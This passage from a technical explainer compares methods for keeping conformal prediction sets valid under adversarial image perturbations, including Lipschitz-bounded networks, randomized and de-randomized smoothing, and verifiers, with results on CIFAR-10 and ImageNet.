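If c is 0.50 and r is 0.03, a label needs a raw output of at least 0.47 to enter the set. On CIFAR-10 at this radius, the sets averaged 1.72 labels. With softmax scores they averaged 2.38. Those sets are larger because a softmax score depends on every label's raw output, so the bound has to allow for one label's output rising by r while all the others fall by r.

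On ImageNet at r = 0.02, the Lipschitz method's sets averaged 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds per picture. CAS with 1,024 copies returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. CAS had only 200 calibration pictures, and the Lipschitz method still averaged 118.5 labels with that number, so calibration size doesn't explain the gap. The network and noise level matter more. CAS used σ = 0.04 and a ResNet-50 apparently not trained on noisy pictures.

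The Lipschitz method's lead over CAS doesn't extend to newer smoothing methods. RCP1, which also needs one pass per image, averaged 14 labels on ImageNet at r = 0.06, using a ResNet trained with noise. Its sets were an eighth the size of the Lipschitz method's, even though its radius was three times as large.

The Lipschitz method can't be applied to every existing classifier. Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is computationally intractable in general, and the usual shortcut of multiplying the constants of its layers gives a very loose bound. Massena and colleagues also note that attention-based networks, including transformers, generally have no such constant. Building the constraint into the network made training 10% to 20% slower in their small timing test but adds no computation at prediction time. The constraint can also reduce accuracy, and a CIFAR-10 network from their experiments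 on corrupted calibration data was right 72.6% of the time. The guarantee covers only Euclidean perturbations, and Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work.

### Checking ordinary sets instead of enlarging them

A Lipschitz constant also lets users estimate, with little compute, how far an attack could lower the coverage of ordinary prediction sets. Massena and colleagues run separate labelled pictures through the network and calculate the share of true labels that would stay in their sets even if an attacker lowered those labels' raw outputs by r. This share estimates the lowest possible coverage under attack. The user keeps the small ordinary sets but accepts that their coverage may fall below 90% under attack.

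The estimate needs a correction because it comes from a finite number of pictures. With 5,000 pictures and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an observed share of 90% guarantees coverage of about 87%. This guarantee holds for all radii at once, so the user doesn't have to choose r beforehand. Gendler and colleagues proposed a similar check in the original RSCP paper, but Massena and colleagues found an error in its proof. The original check reused the calibration pictures, so the new check needs separate pictures.

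### De-randomized smoothing

De-randomized smoothing also averages over noisy copies of the input, but its noise has so few possible patterns that the user can run the model on every copy. Levine and Feizi (2021) developed it for single labels in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*. The ℓ1 norm measures a perturbation by summing the absolute changes to all pixel values.

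Instead of adding noise to a pixel value, the method splits the scale from 0 to 1 at a random point and replaces the value with the middle of the part it falls in. The split point is uniform between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the noise. If it lies above 1, the replacement is 0.5 whatever the original value was. (With λ below 0.5, there can be more than one split.)

If an image's pixel values can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and 2λ is 1.25, only five split points matter: 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 and 1.125. When an attacker changes a pixel from 0.25 to 0.5, only the split at 0.375 separates the two values. The other four splits give the same replacement for both, so the attack affects one copy in five, which equals the change of 0.25 divided by 2λ.

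The union bound adds these probabilities across the whole picture. An attack of total size r changes at most a fraction r/(2λ) of the copies, so the average of scores between 0 and 1 can move by at most r/(2λ). The union bound doesn't require the pixels' split points to be independent, so a single random number can set all of them, which leaves only 2λ × 255 patterns for an ordinary image file. With λ = 0.5, the exact average takes 255 passes, whereas earlier ℓ1 certificates for single labels used about 100,000 random copies.

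Gaussian smoothing doesn't allow this shortcut. If one random number controlled the noise in every pixel, all noisy copies of a picture would lie along a single line. Changing one pixel would move the copies to a different line, so they would no longer overlap with the original copies, and the proof needs that overlap.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used the exact averages in BinCP. The required yes share falls from p to p − r/(2λ), with no margin for sampling error. For p = 0.6, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a label needs a yes on at least 35% of the copies. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. On CIFAR-10, BinCP gave significantly smaller sets with this method than with Gaussian noise at every ℓ1 radius they tested.

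ℓ1 radii are much less demanding than Euclidean ones. Changing 1,000 pixel values by 2 steps out of 255 has a Euclidean length of 0.25 but an ℓ1 length of 7.8. In the example with λ = 0.5, every label enters the set once the ℓ1 radius reaches 0.6. The method therefore suits attacks that change a few pixel values a lot, and offers little protection against small changes spread over the whole picture.

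### Why smoothing tends to win at larger radii

The published CIFAR-10 results for Euclidean perturbations, all with a 90% target, are:

| Method | What it needs | Work per new picture | Radius r | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier at test time | Weights of a small network | About 0.5 seconds of verification | 0.03 | 4.45 |
| Verifier at calibration | Weights of a small network | 1 pass | 0.03 | 5.02 |
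| Lipschitz-bounded network | A specially built network | 1 pass | 0.03 | 1.72 |
| RCP1 | Outputs only | 1 pass | 0.06 | 2.16 |
| BinCP, σ = 0.12 | Outputs only | 2,000 passes | 0.06 | 1.48 |
| BinCP, σ = 0.12 | Outputs only | 2,000 passes | 0.25 | 2.37 |
| BinCP, σ = 0.25 | Outputs only | 2,000 passes | 0.50 | 3.48 |

A verifier's bounds get looser as the radius grows, because more neurons could be either on or off within that distance, and each one adds to the error. Smoothing avoids this because its bound depends only on r/σ, so the user can compensate for a larger radius by adding more noise, though this gradually lowers accuracy.

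Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks both rely on a Lipschitz bound. With smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score can change by at most r/σ. This limit applies only to the average, so the underlying network's output can change arbitrarily sharply. A Lipschitz-bounded network has to satisfy its limit everywhere, which probably makes it harder to train to high accuracy.

Smoothing also did better at certifying single labels when Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) compared certificates on ImageNet at r = 0.14. Smoothing with 2,000 passes certified the right label for 56% of pictures, and a deterministic method with one pass did so for 35%, though the two methods again used different networks. For prediction sets, smoothing probably has an advantage over Lipschitz-bounded networks at large radii, but this is untested. At r = 0.03, the Lipschitz method may well be the best choice for someone who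 can run only one pass.

### Where exact methods are better

An exact method always returns the same set for the same picture, as long as the score has no random tie-breaker. An inspector can therefore reproduce a disputed result, and an attacker gains nothing by submitting a picture repeatedly. RCP1 can't provide repeatable results by keeping its noise fixed, because an attacker could then break its coverage, as Zargarbashi and colleagues show.

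The verifier's test-time version and the Lipschitz method also give a slightly stronger guarantee for each picture than BinCP does, because they don't have to allow a small failure rate for sampling error.

Low compute is a weaker argument for avoiding random sampling than it was. The Lipschitz method needs one pass per picture at both calibration and prediction, but so does RCP1, which works with any classifier. Verifiers need little compute only at prediction, and only in the calibration-time version. De-randomized smoothing still needs hundreds of passes.

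In some applications, the choice of inputs can make even these bounds unnecessary. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) studies attacks in computer network traffic, where an intruder controls only some features of the traffic. It proposes computing the score from a representation that the intruder's changes don't affect. The altered input then has the same score as the original, so the ordinary 90% guarantee holds without adjusting for attacks. Image classifiers can't use this approach against the attacks considered here, because the attacker can change every pixel.
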